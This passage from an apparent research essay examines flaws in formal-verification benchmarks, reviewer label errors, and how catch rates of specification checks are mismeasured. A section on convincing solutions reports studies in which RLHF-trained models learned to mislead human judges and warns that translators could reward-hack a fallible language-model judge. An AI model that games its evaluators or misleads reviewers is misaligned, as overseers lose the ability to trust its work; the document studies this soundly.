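Of these errors, solvers can exploit the weak statements but not, normally, the false ones, which only waste effort and lower the scores of the models that attempt them. The audits that separate the two give very different proportions:

| Material | Statements examined | Unfaithful or corrected | False or unprovable | Weaker than intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
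| *Formal Conjectures*, frozen set | 100 | 14 | 4 | 3 |
| ProofNet | 367 | 204 | 104 | at most 100 |
| miniF2F | 488 | over 300 | 16 | 169 |

At most 100 of the ProofNet statements can be weaker than the original exercises. If an exercise is true, any weaker version of it is also true, so any weak statements must be among the 100 that were unfaithful but not false.

The last row comes from *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, by Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025). They checked by hand every problem in miniF2F, a collection of competition and Olympiad problems that developers of AI provers have long used to compare their systems. In more than half, they found discrepancies between the ordinary-language and Lean statements. They classed 88 statements as simplified and another 81 as excessively simplified. These statements typically left out part of the problem, added a helpful assumption or restricted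 the claim to easier numbers, such as non-negative ones.

They then measured how the errors had affected the scores. Goedel-V2, one of the stronger provers, had proved 73 of the 81 oversimplified statements. After the team restored the intended difficulty, it proved 55. The 16 unprovable statements had lowered its score, since it could prove 9 of them once they were repaired. Because oversimplified statements were far more common, its overall score on the test half of the benchmark fell from 82.0 to 74.2 per cent.

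Another experiment comes close to measuring how many accepted solutions were unintended. Ospanov and colleagues built a pipeline in which one model translated each ordinary-language problem into Lean and another tried to prove the result. Experts kept only translations that matched the text given to the model. The team then compared each accepted proof with the original competition problem. With the best-performing combination of models, Lean accepted proofs for 77.5 per cent of the test problems, but only 49.2 per cent had a proof that also matched the original. So about 37 per cent of the accepted proofs, for roughly 69 of the 244 test problems, established something much easier than the competition had asked. With the corrected benchmark, that share fell to about 6 per cent.

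Those proofs fit the definition of an unintended solution, but unlike an empty list, they were often substantial mathematics that answered a slightly wrong question. Anyone who scored the pipeline only by whether Lean accepted the proofs would have counted them as successes, and Ospanov and colleagues suspect that the field had been doing this inadvertently. This is the strongest evidence here against treating the documented exploits as representative.

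In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu found a similar contrast between tampering and mismatched statements. They examined all 635 miniF2F proofs released for two provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover. Every proof passed their kernel-level check, and none contained a placeholder. But when they used software to score how closely DeepSeek's test statements matched the informal problems, it flagged 15.2 per cent as misaligned. The score is rough because it measures similarity of wording and meaning. The total is close to one that experts had reached, but the two methods may have flagged different statements.

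The largest headline count comes from Ammanamanchi and colleagues, who ran their checkers on five Lean benchmarks and certified 398 defects. Their 10,318 entries include many copies, because they counted 13 released versions of the benchmarks separately, and the same defect can appear in several versions. Half of the defects, 199, come from ProverBench, whose files declare statements as axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. A solver could "prove" such a statement by citing the axiom, unless the evaluation forbids it. Another 79 are counterexamples, which show that a statement is false. The total therefore mixes loopholes with false statements that cannot be proved, and it does not give a rate of either.

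To isolate the effect of dead ends, Ammanamanchi and colleagues repaired 20 statements with certified defects. Two provers had solved none of the originals. After the repairs, one solved 3 and the other solved 2. They also found that repairing weakened statements in ProofNet lowered pass rates. A benchmark can contain both kinds of defect, and their effects partly cancel, so a plausible average score does not show that its statements are sound.

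### Older evidence from hardware and distributed systems

Hardware engineers met the same problem long before language models wrote proofs. They typically require that every request to a device eventually receives a response. If a design mistake prevents requests from ever occurring, the requirement holds trivially and the design passes. Beer and colleagues gave such vacuous passes their first formal treatment. In their experience, typically 20 per cent of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or the model of its environment.

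That figure comes from practice, not from a defined sample, and it describes early runs, when engineers expect to find mistakes. It matters here because these passes looked like any other pass until somebody built a check for them. The check tests whether each part of the specification affects the result. If engineers can replace a part with any other formula and the design still satisfies the specification, that part has no effect, and they should find out why.

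This check would catch the program that always returns an empty list in the empty-list task. No number occurs exactly once in an empty list, so the condition that a number be in the input has no effect on that program. But a program that sorts the list, removes duplicates and then drops the largest number also satisfies the faulty specification, and it would pass the check because the condition does affect it. The same defect in a specification can therefore allow one exploit that is easy to detect and others that are much harder to detect.

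Distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network, provide a more systematic precedent. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems with machine-checked proofs of correctness. They found 16 bugs through code review and testing. Eleven were in what they call the shim layer, the mostly unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools, including one that caused a build tool to report that a program had passed verification when the prover had crashed. The other two were in specifications.

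One of the specification bugs was a loophole that no one had used. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, so a server should recognise the duplicate and carry out the request only once. The IronFleet system did this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program to switch off the duplicate check, and the broken version still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they already knew of the gap and that their definition of the guarantee did not include handling duplicates. Fonseca and colleagues say that the gap was not obvious to them at first, so an outside user could easily have relied on a guarantee that nobody had proved.

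They also built a tool that searches for such gaps by disabling random pieces of code and rerunning the verifier. A human had to choose which functions to test. To find a change that removed the duplicate check and still verified, the tool needed an average of 18 attempts on one function, 377 on another and 8,015 on a third.

The study is also encouraging for verification, because more than eight months of searching turned up no bugs in the proved implementations of the protocols, which are notoriously hard to program correctly. The bugs were at the interface between the proof's assumptions and the rest of the system. Fonseca and colleagues write that, as in any study of this kind, it is hard to judge how many bugs they missed. They tried to reduce the number by checking whether each bug in one system also occurred in the others, and by looking for types of bug already known from unverified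 systems.

### Whether re-audits show that the process works

A defender of the original argument can reply that all these errors were found. *Formal Conjectures* takes this view of its own fixes, noting that every caught error lowers the error rate of later releases. Its maintainers regularly run the AI prover AlphaProof on the repository and inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs, which mainly expose misformalisations. They also inspect by hand any claimed proof or disproof of an open conjecture.

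The Annals team fixed its 11 mistakes before releasing the statements, so the mistakes misled nobody. Corrected versions of ProofNet and miniF2F now exist, and the miniF2F corrections cut the share of unintended proofs from 37 to 6 per cent in the experiment described above. AI systems have also made re-audits much cheaper and find errors that experts had missed.

But the reply supports a different claim. The original premise was that ordinary checking catches unintended solutions quickly and with little effort, whereas the re-audits show that later, more thorough checking catches some that ordinary checking missed. In the meantime, anyone who relied on the earlier check was wrong, and the later one took extra work. People re-audit public benchmarks because many research groups use them and publish their scores, but a company's internal specification may never be checked again. Its accepted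 solutions also won't get the attention that mathematicians give to proofs of open conjectures, which are rare enough for somebody to inspect each one.

AI provers also miss some errors in formalised statements. They expose an error when it makes the statement easy to prove or disprove. If the error leaves a hard problem hard, the prover fails just as it would have on the correct version, so the failure doesn't reveal the error.

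Harmonic's prover, Aristotle, proved the statement of Erdős Problem 124 in the *Formal Conjectures* repository. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, the proof exploited a formulation weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody had noticed the error until this trivial proof appeared. According to the repository's own paper, the statement contained an unintended extra hypothesis, but the proof did not rely on it. The two accounts may refer to different discrepancies. In either case, people looked closely at the statement because a famous problem appeared to have been solved.

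The reply would be better supported if a new team examined corrected material with a stronger method and found almost nothing. The Annals statements come closest to this. They were released on a public leaderboard in August 2026, and by early October outside participants had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 and nobody had reported another misformalisation. Those proofs show that the 40 statements are true, but a true statement can still be too weak, and less than two months had passed. ProofNet is evidence against the reply, because its latest audit found far more errors than the earlier correction did.

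The evidence on miniF2F conflicts. Ospanov and colleagues say they have a formal proof of every statement in their two corrected versions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' checkers nevertheless certified 8 defects in each, including 3 counterexamples. A statement cannot have both a valid proof and a counterexample, so the two teams probably used different releases, or one of them made a mistake.

### How long defects stayed hidden

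Later discovery matters because defects can go unnoticed for much longer than a few days, though the delay varies widely among the dated cases. The inner-product statement that covered only complex numbers was public from 2023 until it was corrected in 2026. Researchers had used miniF2F for about four years before the full re-audit of 2025, although others had reported individual errors earlier and some defects may date only from its conversion to Lean 4. The oldest slip in the Annals papers is in a theorem published in 2020, which fails in a degenerate case with zero variables. The error in Problem 124 was in the public repository for at most about seven months.

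In these sources, the error that went unnoticed longest was in an ordinary-language text. In 1968 Erdős and András Hajnal asked a question about infinite graphs in which a certain quantity had to be *at most* countably infinite. When Erdős repeated the question in 1969, he left out "at most". According to *Formal Conjectures*, the ambiguity became clear only after someone drafted a Lean version and trivial solutions turned up, more than fifty years later. A formal statement copied from the 1969 text would have contained the same error.

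These individual cases are subject to the same selection as the exploits themselves, because only defects that somebody has found have a known duration. A defect that has gone unnoticed in ProofNet since 2023 would not enter any average, so the average over known cases will tend to be too short. *Formal Conjectures* would be a good place to measure this properly, because its public history records when contributors added and changed each statement. To avoid the bias, an analyst would have to treat statements without a known error as still under observation rather than as correct, as a medical study does with patients who are alive when it ends.

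## Errors in the labels used to measure catch rates

Researchers usually score an automatic check by comparing its verdicts with labels from human reviewers. Re-audits show that such reviewers miss defects, so some of those labels are wrong. Premise 3 of the argument that unintended solutions are a minor nuisance is that the labels behind the reported rates are correct. Wrong labels can make a check look better or worse than it is, depending mainly on whether the check misses the same cases as the reviewers.

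### How a wrong label changes a measured rate

Suppose that solvers have produced 100 unintended solutions. Reviewers recognise 60 of them and label the other 40 as intended. A check then flags 57 of the 60 and 8 of the 40:

| | Labelled unintended | Missed by the reviewers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the check | 57 | 8 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 32 | 35 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Anyone who relies on the labels sees only the first column and reports a catch rate of 57 out of 60, or 95 per cent. The true rate is 65 per cent, and the check missed 35 unintended solutions, not 3. Under these labels, the check's 8 extra catches also count as false alarms, so a developer who tuned the check to avoid them would make it worse.

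In general, let r be the share of unintended solutions that the reviewers label as such. Let a be the check's catch rate on those, and b its catch rate on the ones the reviewers missed. If the reviewers never label an intended solution as unintended, the apparent catch rate is a, while the true rate is ra + (1 − r)b. The apparent rate is therefore too high by

(1 − r)(a − b),

which here is 0.4 × (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.30. The two rates agree if a = b, meaning that the check's hits are independent of the reviewers' hits. A check that caught 65 per cent of each group would flag 39 of the 60 and 26 of the 40, and its apparent catch rate would be correct. The labels would still count 26 of its catches as false alarms.

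Researchers who evaluate medical tests have the same difficulty, because the established test they compare against can miss infections. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example in which the reference test detects half of all infected patients and never gives a false positive. A new test that detects 80 per cent of infections appears to detect 80 per cent if the two tests' results are independent among infected patients, but 96 per cent if the results have a correlation of 0.4. In both cases, the new test appears to give more false positives than it does.

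Label errors can also make a good check look worse. Given 100 unintended solutions and 900 intended ones, a perfect check would flag all of the former and none of the latter. If reviewers label only 60 of the unintended solutions and 20 of the intended ones as unintended, the perfect check's measured catch rate is 60 out of 80, or 75 per cent, and it appears to raise 40 false alarms. A second check that copied the reviewers' labels would have a measured catch rate of 100 per cent and no apparent false alarms, although it would miss 40 unintended solutions.

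*Different latent class models were used and evaluated* examined tests for campylobacter, a bacterial infection, and found that judging the other tests against laboratory culture made all of them look less accurate than they were. According to *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, reference errors that are independent of the classifier's errors commonly make the classifier look worse, while strongly correlated errors make it look better. Correlation is likely when the classifier and the reference rely on the same evidence.

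Correlated errors seem more likely for formal specifications because human reviewers and language models read the same problem text and Lean code, and a misleading name or an easily overlooked condition can fool both. The CLEVER audit is vulnerable to this problem because language models produced both its initial labels and the flags scored against them. Planted errors, such as those in Clover's main test, largely avoid it.

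Statisticians can correct for an imperfect reference standard if they know how often it is wrong in each direction. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) compares two such methods. Reviewers of formal specifications seldom know these error rates, so the practical alternative is to recheck the labels.

### ConsistencyCheck before and after re-verification

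One group scored two checks on the same statements before and after such a re-examination. The statements came from ConsistencyCheck, a benchmark that *ReForm* (2025) introduced. It contains 859 pairs from miniF2F and ProofNet, each a problem in ordinary language and its Lean statement. Two experts independently judged whether each Lean statement kept the meaning of its problem, and a third, more senior expert settled disagreements.

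In *FYAN*, Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2026) drew 300 of these pairs, half labelled consistent and half inconsistent. Their first check, the "direct judge", asks a language model once whether the Lean statement is faithful. The second is the audit in their own system, Fyan, which makes the same model match every object, hypothesis and claim in the text with its counterpart in Lean. An ordinary program then grades each match from 0 to 3, gives the whole statement the lowest of these grades and accepts only grades 2 and 3. A condition missing from the Lean version leaves an unmatched entry, which good matches elsewhere cannot offset.

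Zhao and colleagues then re-verified all 300 statements. Claude Opus 5.5 sorted them into four classes without seeing the original labels or the verdicts of either check, and the researchers confirmed every final class. Of the 150 statements labelled consistent, 94 said the same as the text, apart from differences a reader sees at a glance. Another 36 needed an argument to show that they were equivalent to the text, 12 relied on a reading or assumption that the text did not give, and 8 were not equivalent to it. The researchers relabelled these 56 as inconsistent. The 150 statements already labelled inconsistent kept that label.

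| | Direct judge, original labels | Direct judge, new labels | Fyan audit, original labels | Fyan audit, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent statements flagged | 123 of 150 (82%) | 131 of 206 (64%) | 131 of 150 (87%) | 160 of 206 (78%) |
| False alarms | 8 of 150 | 0 of 94 | 39 of 150 | 10 of 94 |
| Correct verdicts overall | 88% | 75% | 81% | 81% |

As in the worked example, many apparent false alarms became catches, and both catch rates fell. The new labels also reversed the ranking on overall accuracy, putting the audit ahead of the direct judge. The audit's lead in catch rate under the original labels depended on 7 of its 131 catches. In those 7 runs the model failed to produce a valid record, which Zhao and colleagues count as a rejection. Without them, the audit caught 83 per cent, about the same as the direct judge.

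The relabelled statements also show that both checks were more likely to miss inconsistencies that the experts had missed. The direct judge flagged 82 per cent of the statements that the experts had called inconsistent but only 8 of the 56 (14 per cent) that they had passed. The audit flagged 87 and 52 per cent respectively. Neither check was close to independent of the labels, although part of the gap is probably because many of the 56 contain mild discrepancies, which are harder to spot.

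Even the new catch rates may be too high for the benchmark as a whole. The sample was designed to be half inconsistent, but *ReForm* reports errors in only 16.4 per cent of the miniF2F statements and 38.5 per cent of the ProofNet ones, or about a quarter of all 859. The full benchmark therefore has a larger share of statements labelled consistent, and so a larger share of inconsistent statements mislabelled as consistent. If the sample is otherwise representative, the catch rates over the full benchmark would be roughly 70 per cent for the audit and 50 per cent for the direct judge.

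### How much of the change comes from a stricter criterion

Most of the change comes from the criterion rather than from plain mistakes by the experts. Relabelling turned 29 of the audit's false alarms into catches, but only 8 statements were not equivalent to their texts. At least 21 of the 29 therefore depend on the stricter criterion or on an unstated reading. If Zhao and colleagues had relabelled only those 8 statements, the direct judge's catch rate would have been between 78 and 83 per cent and the audit's between 83 and 88, depending on how many of the 8 each had flagged. Neither rate would have moved by more than about four points.

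The stricter standard also favours the audit, because Zhao and colleagues relabelled the statements by the criterion encoded in the audit's list of permitted conversions. They gave the direct judge a similar criterion in words, yet it accepted 48 of the 56 relabelled statements. The first sorting was blind, so the audit's rejections could not influence which statements were picked for relabelling. But the new labels mainly test whether the audit applies its own standard correctly, and a reader who prefers the experts' standard can reasonably rely on the original figures.

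The experts' standard often fits the question of unintended solutions better. If a short argument shows that a Lean statement is equivalent to the text, a proof of it still settles the intended theorem, so most of the 36 statements in that class would not lead to an unintended solution. Zhao and colleagues give two reasons for being strict anyway. First, anyone who accepts equivalence by argument has to limit how long the argument may be, and they see no clear place to set that limit. Second, in a library where later proofs build on earlier ones, accepting a wrong statement does more harm than rejecting a correct one. A false alarm leads to one more attempt at the translation, whereas nobody rechecks a wrong statement once the system has accepted it.

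The 12 statements that rely on an unstated assumption are harder to classify. In one exercise, the reader has to show that a square root exists for any normal operator on a complex inner product space. The Lean version adds that the space has finite dimension, which the exercise does not mention but its textbook assumes throughout. Whether a proof of the Lean version is unintended depends on whether the exercise's author meant that assumption to apply. The experts thought so, but the stricter standard doesn't allow unstated assumptions.

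The remaining 8 are errors by either standard. One exercise concerns two permutations that move no element in common and whose product is the identity. The Lean version requires every element to be moved by exactly one of the two, which contradicts the condition on the product, so the theorem is vacuous. Experts in Lean and mathematics had labelled it consistent. Another Lean statement omits the condition that a region is connected and is false without it. Eight errors among 150 statements labelled consistent is about 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 10 per cent. The experts did fairly well, but even labels from this careful procedure contain defects of the kind that a check is supposed to find.

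### Re-examining only the disagreements

*SemantEq* changed labels by a different procedure. It used ProofNetVerif, a set of 3,752 model-written Lean statements that Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024) released with their correction of ProofNet in *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*. They had labelled each statement by comparing it with the problem in ordinary language, judging each one twice to reduce mistakes.

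*SemantEq* instead compares each statement with a trusted Lean reference. Its search program accepts a pair only if it can turn each statement into the other through a limited set of steps, such as reordering conditions or rewriting with an equation from Lean's library. Proving that the two statements imply each other is not enough, because any two theorems do, even ones as unrelated as "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational". A companion tool applies similar rules to proofs that a language model has written.

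The team tested the search program on 1,303 pairs, of which ProofNetVerif labelled 471 equivalent. They then reviewed equivalent labels and changed 102 to non-equivalent. They reviewed 88 of those 102 because no version of the search program had accepted the pair and the companion tool had certified at most one direction of the equivalence. The other 14 came from a language model's screening and from manual rulings. A person made every final decision, but nobody reviewed the pairs labelled non-equivalent.

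The program accepted the same 242 equivalent pairs before and after the review, but the number of pairs labelled equivalent fell from 471 to 369, so the share it accepted rose from 51.4 to 65.6 per cent. *SemantEq* calls this share recall, but it is not a catch rate. The new labels lowered the false-alarm rate, the share of equivalent pairs wrongly rejected, from 49 to 34 per cent. The catch rate was 100 per cent under both sets of labels, because the program accepted no pair labelled non-equivalent.

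Selecting pairs this way could only improve the program's score, because the program had rejected all 88 of them. The score stayed the same if the reviewer kept the label, and a false alarm became a correct rejection if the reviewer changed it. Wrong labels that would have counted against the program were less likely to be reviewed. Suppose that 5 per cent of the 832 pairs labelled non-equivalent were really equivalent. The program rejected all of those too, so it would have about 42 more false alarms, and its recall would be 59 per cent instead of 65.6.

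This bias is well known from medical testing, where laboratories often retest only the samples on which a new test and the reference disagree. Suppose the two agree on 900 of 1,000 samples and the other 100 are settled by coin toss. About 50 of the tosses will favour the new test, and if the laboratory corrects the reference to match, agreement rises from 90 to 95 per cent, even though the coin contains no information about the patients. Agreement rises because retesting can turn a disagreement into an agreement, while samples that both tests got wrong in the same way count as agreements and are never retested.

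Medical studies differ in how they handle such retests. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* reports 86 disagreements between a new test and its comparator. A third test agreed with the new one in 55 cases and with the comparator in 31. Correcting the comparator's results to match the third test would have removed 55 of the new test's apparent errors and added none. The study did not reclassify any results, on the grounds that a third test used only on disagreements does not establish which result was correct. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* also investigated disagreements but left its performance figures unchanged. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, by contrast, reports that the new test's agreement with positive reference results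 rose to 95.3 per cent after further testing of 62 disagreements.

*SemantEq* discloses its procedure and reports results under both sets of labels. The search program beats an older method, BEq+, under both, so the main comparison doesn't depend on the review. BEq+ also gained almost as much from the new labels, rising from 48.8 to 61.8 per cent. Some of the old labels were clearly wrong. Two candidate statements claimed that a certain infinite product of intervals is not locally compact, although the space is compact. The annotators had labelled both pairs equivalent and BEq+ had accepted both, so the old labels counted these errors as successes for BEq+.

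*SemantEq* attributes at least eight other changes to comparing each statement with the reference instead of the text. Four concern an exercise about ordered sets, where the reference uses partial orders and the candidates assume a linear order. The textbook's ordered sets are linear, so a candidate can be faithful to the exercise and still differ from the reference.

In one case outside ProofNetVerif, the team changed a label because the companion tool rejected the pair. They had a handwritten Lean proof that two versions of an Olympiad problem were logically equivalent, and a strong language model also classified them as equivalent. In one version the functions are positive by definition, and in the other positivity is among the conditions to be proved. The tool kept rejecting proofs that derived the second version from the first. After four rounds of revision one reason for rejection remained,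 and the team decided that the two versions made different claims and relabelled the pair as non-equivalent. When they moved positivity into the assumptions, the tool accepted both directions, which supports their reading. But they looked this closely because the tool had rejected the pair, and they would probably have kept the original label if it had accepted.

Zhao and colleagues avoided this kind of selection by rechecking every statement blind, although their own standard still affected the result. A smaller project could get much of the benefit by reviewing a random sample of agreements along with the disagreements and hiding the tool's verdicts from the reviewers.

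### Why agreement between reviewers is not accuracy

Each item in ConsistencyCheck and in the study by Poiroux and colleagues was judged twice, which catches many careless slips. Agreement shows that another reviewer would probably give the same label, but the label can still be wrong. If two reviewers flag the same 60 of 100 unintended solutions, they agree on all 100 but both miss 40.

How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether the two miss the same cases. If each catches 80 of 100 unintended solutions, both miss 4 when their misses are independent and 20 when their misses coincide completely. Reviewers who work separately can still miss the same cases because some are harder to catch. In the earlier example, half the exploits had a 90 per cent chance of detection and half had 10 per cent, so a reviewer caught half of them on average. Two such reviewers would both miss 1 per cent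 of the easy half and 81 per cent of the hard half, or 41 per cent overall, compared with 25 per cent if every exploit had a 50 per cent chance of detection.

*Assessing Diagnostic Tests* proposes a correction for medical studies in which experts interpret both the new test and the reference. The correction uses kappa, a measure of how much experts agree beyond chance. It can account for readings that vary between experts but can't detect an error they all make, because a shared error increases agreement.

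The six ConsistencyCheck annotators, all senior doctoral candidates, attended joint training sessions that standardised how to treat ambiguous cases. This can prevent individual errors and makes the labels more uniform, but any mistake in the guidance would affect all six annotators. Agreement within a team is also weak evidence of agreement between teams. The ConsistencyCheck annotators found errors in 16.4 per cent of the miniF2F statements, about 80 of 488, while Ospanov and colleagues found discrepancies in more than 300. The teams may have used different versions and certainly had different standards, but either count alone would give a badly misleading impression of how settled the number of errors is.

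The classic evidence on shared errors comes from software engineering. Some safety-critical systems run several versions of a program, written by separate teams, and take a majority vote. This works best if the versions fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test inputs. Most versions were very reliable. But several versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict, because different programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. Knight and Leveson therefore rejected the assumption for these programs.

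Reviewers who work separately from the same informal text are in a similar position, as are language models that learned from similar data. Extra reviewers or versions still catch errors that are not shared, but the experiment shows that multiplying their individual error rates is not a sound way to calculate the error rate that remains. Even unrelated faults can coincide if someone looks for the combination. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug and warned that a malicious proof could exploit it together with an unrelated bug in a separate checker.

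### Solutions that models learn to make convincing

The reviewers' error rate can also rise if developers train solvers to win the reviewers' approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on this, which used ordinary questions and programs with no formal verification. The models were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people are expected to approve of. People then had between three and ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. The training made the models better at convincing these judges but no better at the tasks. The rate at which judges accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 per cent on a reading-comprehension task and by 18.3 per cent on a programming task.

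Those models are now old, and reviewers with more time or better tools might have done better. Still, the judges' catch rate on the original model would have overestimated their catch rate on the trained one. A solver cannot get an invalid proof past the Lean kernel, but people or language models judge whether a specification matches its intent, and training can exploit their mistakes. *SemantEq* likewise warns that a model trained against an automatic evaluator that accepts unfaithful statements learns to write them.

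*FormaRL* (2025), a later paper on formalisation, describes a system that learns to translate mathematics into Lean and receives a reward when a language model judges the translation consistent with the text. The paper warns that the judge's mistakes could lead to reward hacking, in which the translator learns to satisfy the judge instead of translating correctly. With eight attempts per problem, the share of incorrect translations that the judge rejects (its specificity) can fall to 52 per cent on miniF2F and 16 per cent on ProofNet. Repeated attempts make any fallible check more likely to accept at least one wrong translation. A judge that independently rejects each wrong translation with 80 per cent probability has only a 17 per cent chance of rejecting eight in a row. The figures show that a translator could exploit the judge, but they are not evidence that this happened.

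*ReForm* offers some evidence in the other direction. Its developers trained a translator with rewards from a judge called CriticLean, and afterwards asked experts to assess the results:

| Share of translations rated correct | miniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| CriticLean, the judge used in training | 92.2% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3, a judge not used for the training rewards | 87.7% | 65.6% |
| Human experts | 86.1% | 69.4% |

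If the translator had learned to exploit CriticLean, CriticLean's scores should be well above the experts'. On ProofNet the two are equal. On miniF2F CriticLean's score is 6 points higher, but it also scored an earlier translator from another group about 6 points higher than Qwen3 did, so it may give higher scores in general. *ReForm* concludes that automated judges are reliable enough for its comparisons. That is plausible for differences as large as the ones it reports, but its calculation treats the judge's mistakes as random, and mistakes that favour one system's style of translation would not average out.

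Equal totals also do not show that the judge and the experts agreed about individual translations, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can cancel out. The experts belonged to the team that had labelled ConsistencyCheck, where about 5 per cent of the statements labelled consistent later proved not to be equivalent to their texts. A translation that misled both CriticLean and these experts would count as correct in both rows.

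## Whether rates from small, readable tasks hold for large ones

Even if every label is correct, a measured rate applies only to tasks like the ones in the study. Premise 4 of the argument that unintended solutions are a minor nuisance is that the studied tasks resemble the ones that matter. Most studies have used short, self-contained exercises, whereas the behaviour of working software depends on code in many functions and files. On larger tasks, solvers might produce more unintended solutions, reviewers might catch a smaller share of them, or both.

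### Benchmarks of short exercises

Verina, another collection of programming problems in Lean, contains 189 tasks, and CLEVER contains 161. Each task in both collections asks for a small stand-alone program. The vericoding tasks and Clover's test programs are similarly short. A specification for such a task describes little more than one function, so a reader can keep all of it in mind while looking for a mistake.

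Language models can write good specifications for programs of this size. Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, collected 110 Dafny programs, which averaged about 23 lines including tests. They removed the annotations and asked models to write new ones. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together, given the verifier's error messages after each failed attempt, produced annotations that verified for 108 programs. Faria and colleagues then compared the preconditions and postconditions with expert versions by hand and judged them logically equivalent for 106 of the 110 programs (96.4 per cent).

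The other four did not open a loophole. One postcondition required a search to return the first occurrence of a value, although the description allowed any occurrence. Three preconditions allowed inputs that the description excluded, such as an empty array, but the programs still met their contracts on those inputs.

However, the conditions were favourable. The models received finished, correct code, so they could infer much of the contract from it, and all four deviations matched the code. Each program also came with test assertions that filtered out weak contracts before the comparison. Dafny checks a method call using only the method's contract, so it cannot prove the expected result if the contract also allows other results. In 7 of Claude's failed attempts, the program met its contract but the tests failed because the postcondition was weak or missing.

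A test of this kind would have exposed the loophole in the empty-list task. The faulty specification allows many wrong outputs for the sample list, so no verifier could use it to prove that the output is the expected one. For a small function, this check takes little more work than writing down the right answer for a few inputs.

Faria and colleagues fitted a statistical model to their results and found that, even among these short programs, ten extra lines of code roughly halve the odds that the annotations verify if the number of annotations stays the same. The model predicts whether the proof succeeds, not whether the contract is right. They also warn that their results may not carry over to larger programs.

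The model gets less help in the 581 tasks of *Verus-SpecGym*. The tasks come from Codeforces, a programming competition site, and the model has to write a specification from the problem text and some examples, without seeing a solution. The evaluator turns the specification into a program and runs it on the site's official tests and on "hacks", inputs that competitors devised to break each other's solutions. To pass, a specification has to accept every valid input and correct output in these tests and reject every invalid input and wrong output.

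Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed for 77.8 per cent of the tasks. Other frontier models scored between 51.1 and 57.8 per cent, and often failed on problems for which they could write correct code. Adding more tests steadily lowered the scores, so even these scores may be too high. Competition problems are intricate but short, so the success rate can fall well below 96 per cent even on small tasks.

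### Specifications for fixes to real software

*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) moved from exercises to existing software. It started with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem comes with the code as it stood at the time, the fix the developers adopted, and hidden tests that a correct fix should pass.

For each problem, AI agents wrote a specification of the corrected behaviour and a program that provably satisfies it, once for each of three verification systems: Nagini, which verifies Python code with added contracts; Velvet, a small programming language inside Lean; and Lean itself. A version in structured English, which no verifier can check, served for comparison.

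Verifying a whole project such as the web framework Django would be impractical, so each specification covers only a few functions that matter to the fix. When those functions called others that the fix did not change, the agents either included these in the formal model or wrote axioms about them, which the proof assumes are true. One axiom, for example, was that a certain function returns all the points of a plot in order.

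The verified program is a formal model of the fix, separate from the Python code that runs in the project. The proof is therefore useful only if the specification matches the intent, the axioms are true of the real functions, and the verified program behaves like the real fix. The verifier cannot establish any of these, so Ma and colleagues put every specification through thirteen checks before admitting it. The main mechanical ones were:

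| Check | Requirement | Amount of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | The code before the fix fails the specification | 1,709 old versions, from the first 500 problems alone |
| Mutation | Slightly altered versions of the verified program fail | 25,457 altered versions |
| Test programs | Correct alternative programs pass and wrong ones fail | 23,482 programs |
| Conformance | The verified program and the fixed Python code give the same results | about 188 million inputs |
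| Axioms | The axioms hold when the real functions run | 25.7 million observations |

The counts in every row but the first include a second set of larger tasks. A further check rejected placeholders such as Lean's `sorry`. For Velvet and Lean, the conformance check could not run the verified program directly, so it used a Python translation written by an agent, which Ma and colleagues consider the least reliable step.

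The other checks used language models as adversaries, none of which had access to the developers' fix. One looked for a step where the verified program and the real fix differed. A second tried to write a wrong program that satisfied the specification, and a third looked for a case where the specification and the problem report conflicted. The last tried to infer the fix from the specification, since one that revealed it would spoil the benchmark.

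Ma and colleagues checked each flaw an auditor reported. If an auditor proposed a wrong program, for example, they ran the verifier on it. When an attack succeeded, they sent the specification back for revision and kept the attack as a permanent test.

### Why mutation testing misses omitted behaviour

Mutation testing makes many copies of a correct program, each with one small change, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. The more of these mutants a specification rejects, the more tightly it constrains the program. By Ma and colleagues' count, the released specifications rejected 99.17 per cent, but this excludes 83 mutants that the verifier neither rejected nor accepted. With those included, the specifications rejected 25,163 of 25,457, or 98.85 per cent.

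But the score gives no information about behaviour that the specification leaves out. A problem in Django shows why. When Django deleted a simple object from the database, it left the object's identifier in memory, and the developers added one line to clear it. Ma and colleagues list five requirements for this fix:

- The identifier must be gone afterwards.
- The code must clear the right attribute, which need not be called `id`.
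- It must do so after the deletion, so that a failed deletion does not leave an object that appears to be gone.
- The reported number of deleted rows must stay the same.
- The fix must not cause an extra database query.

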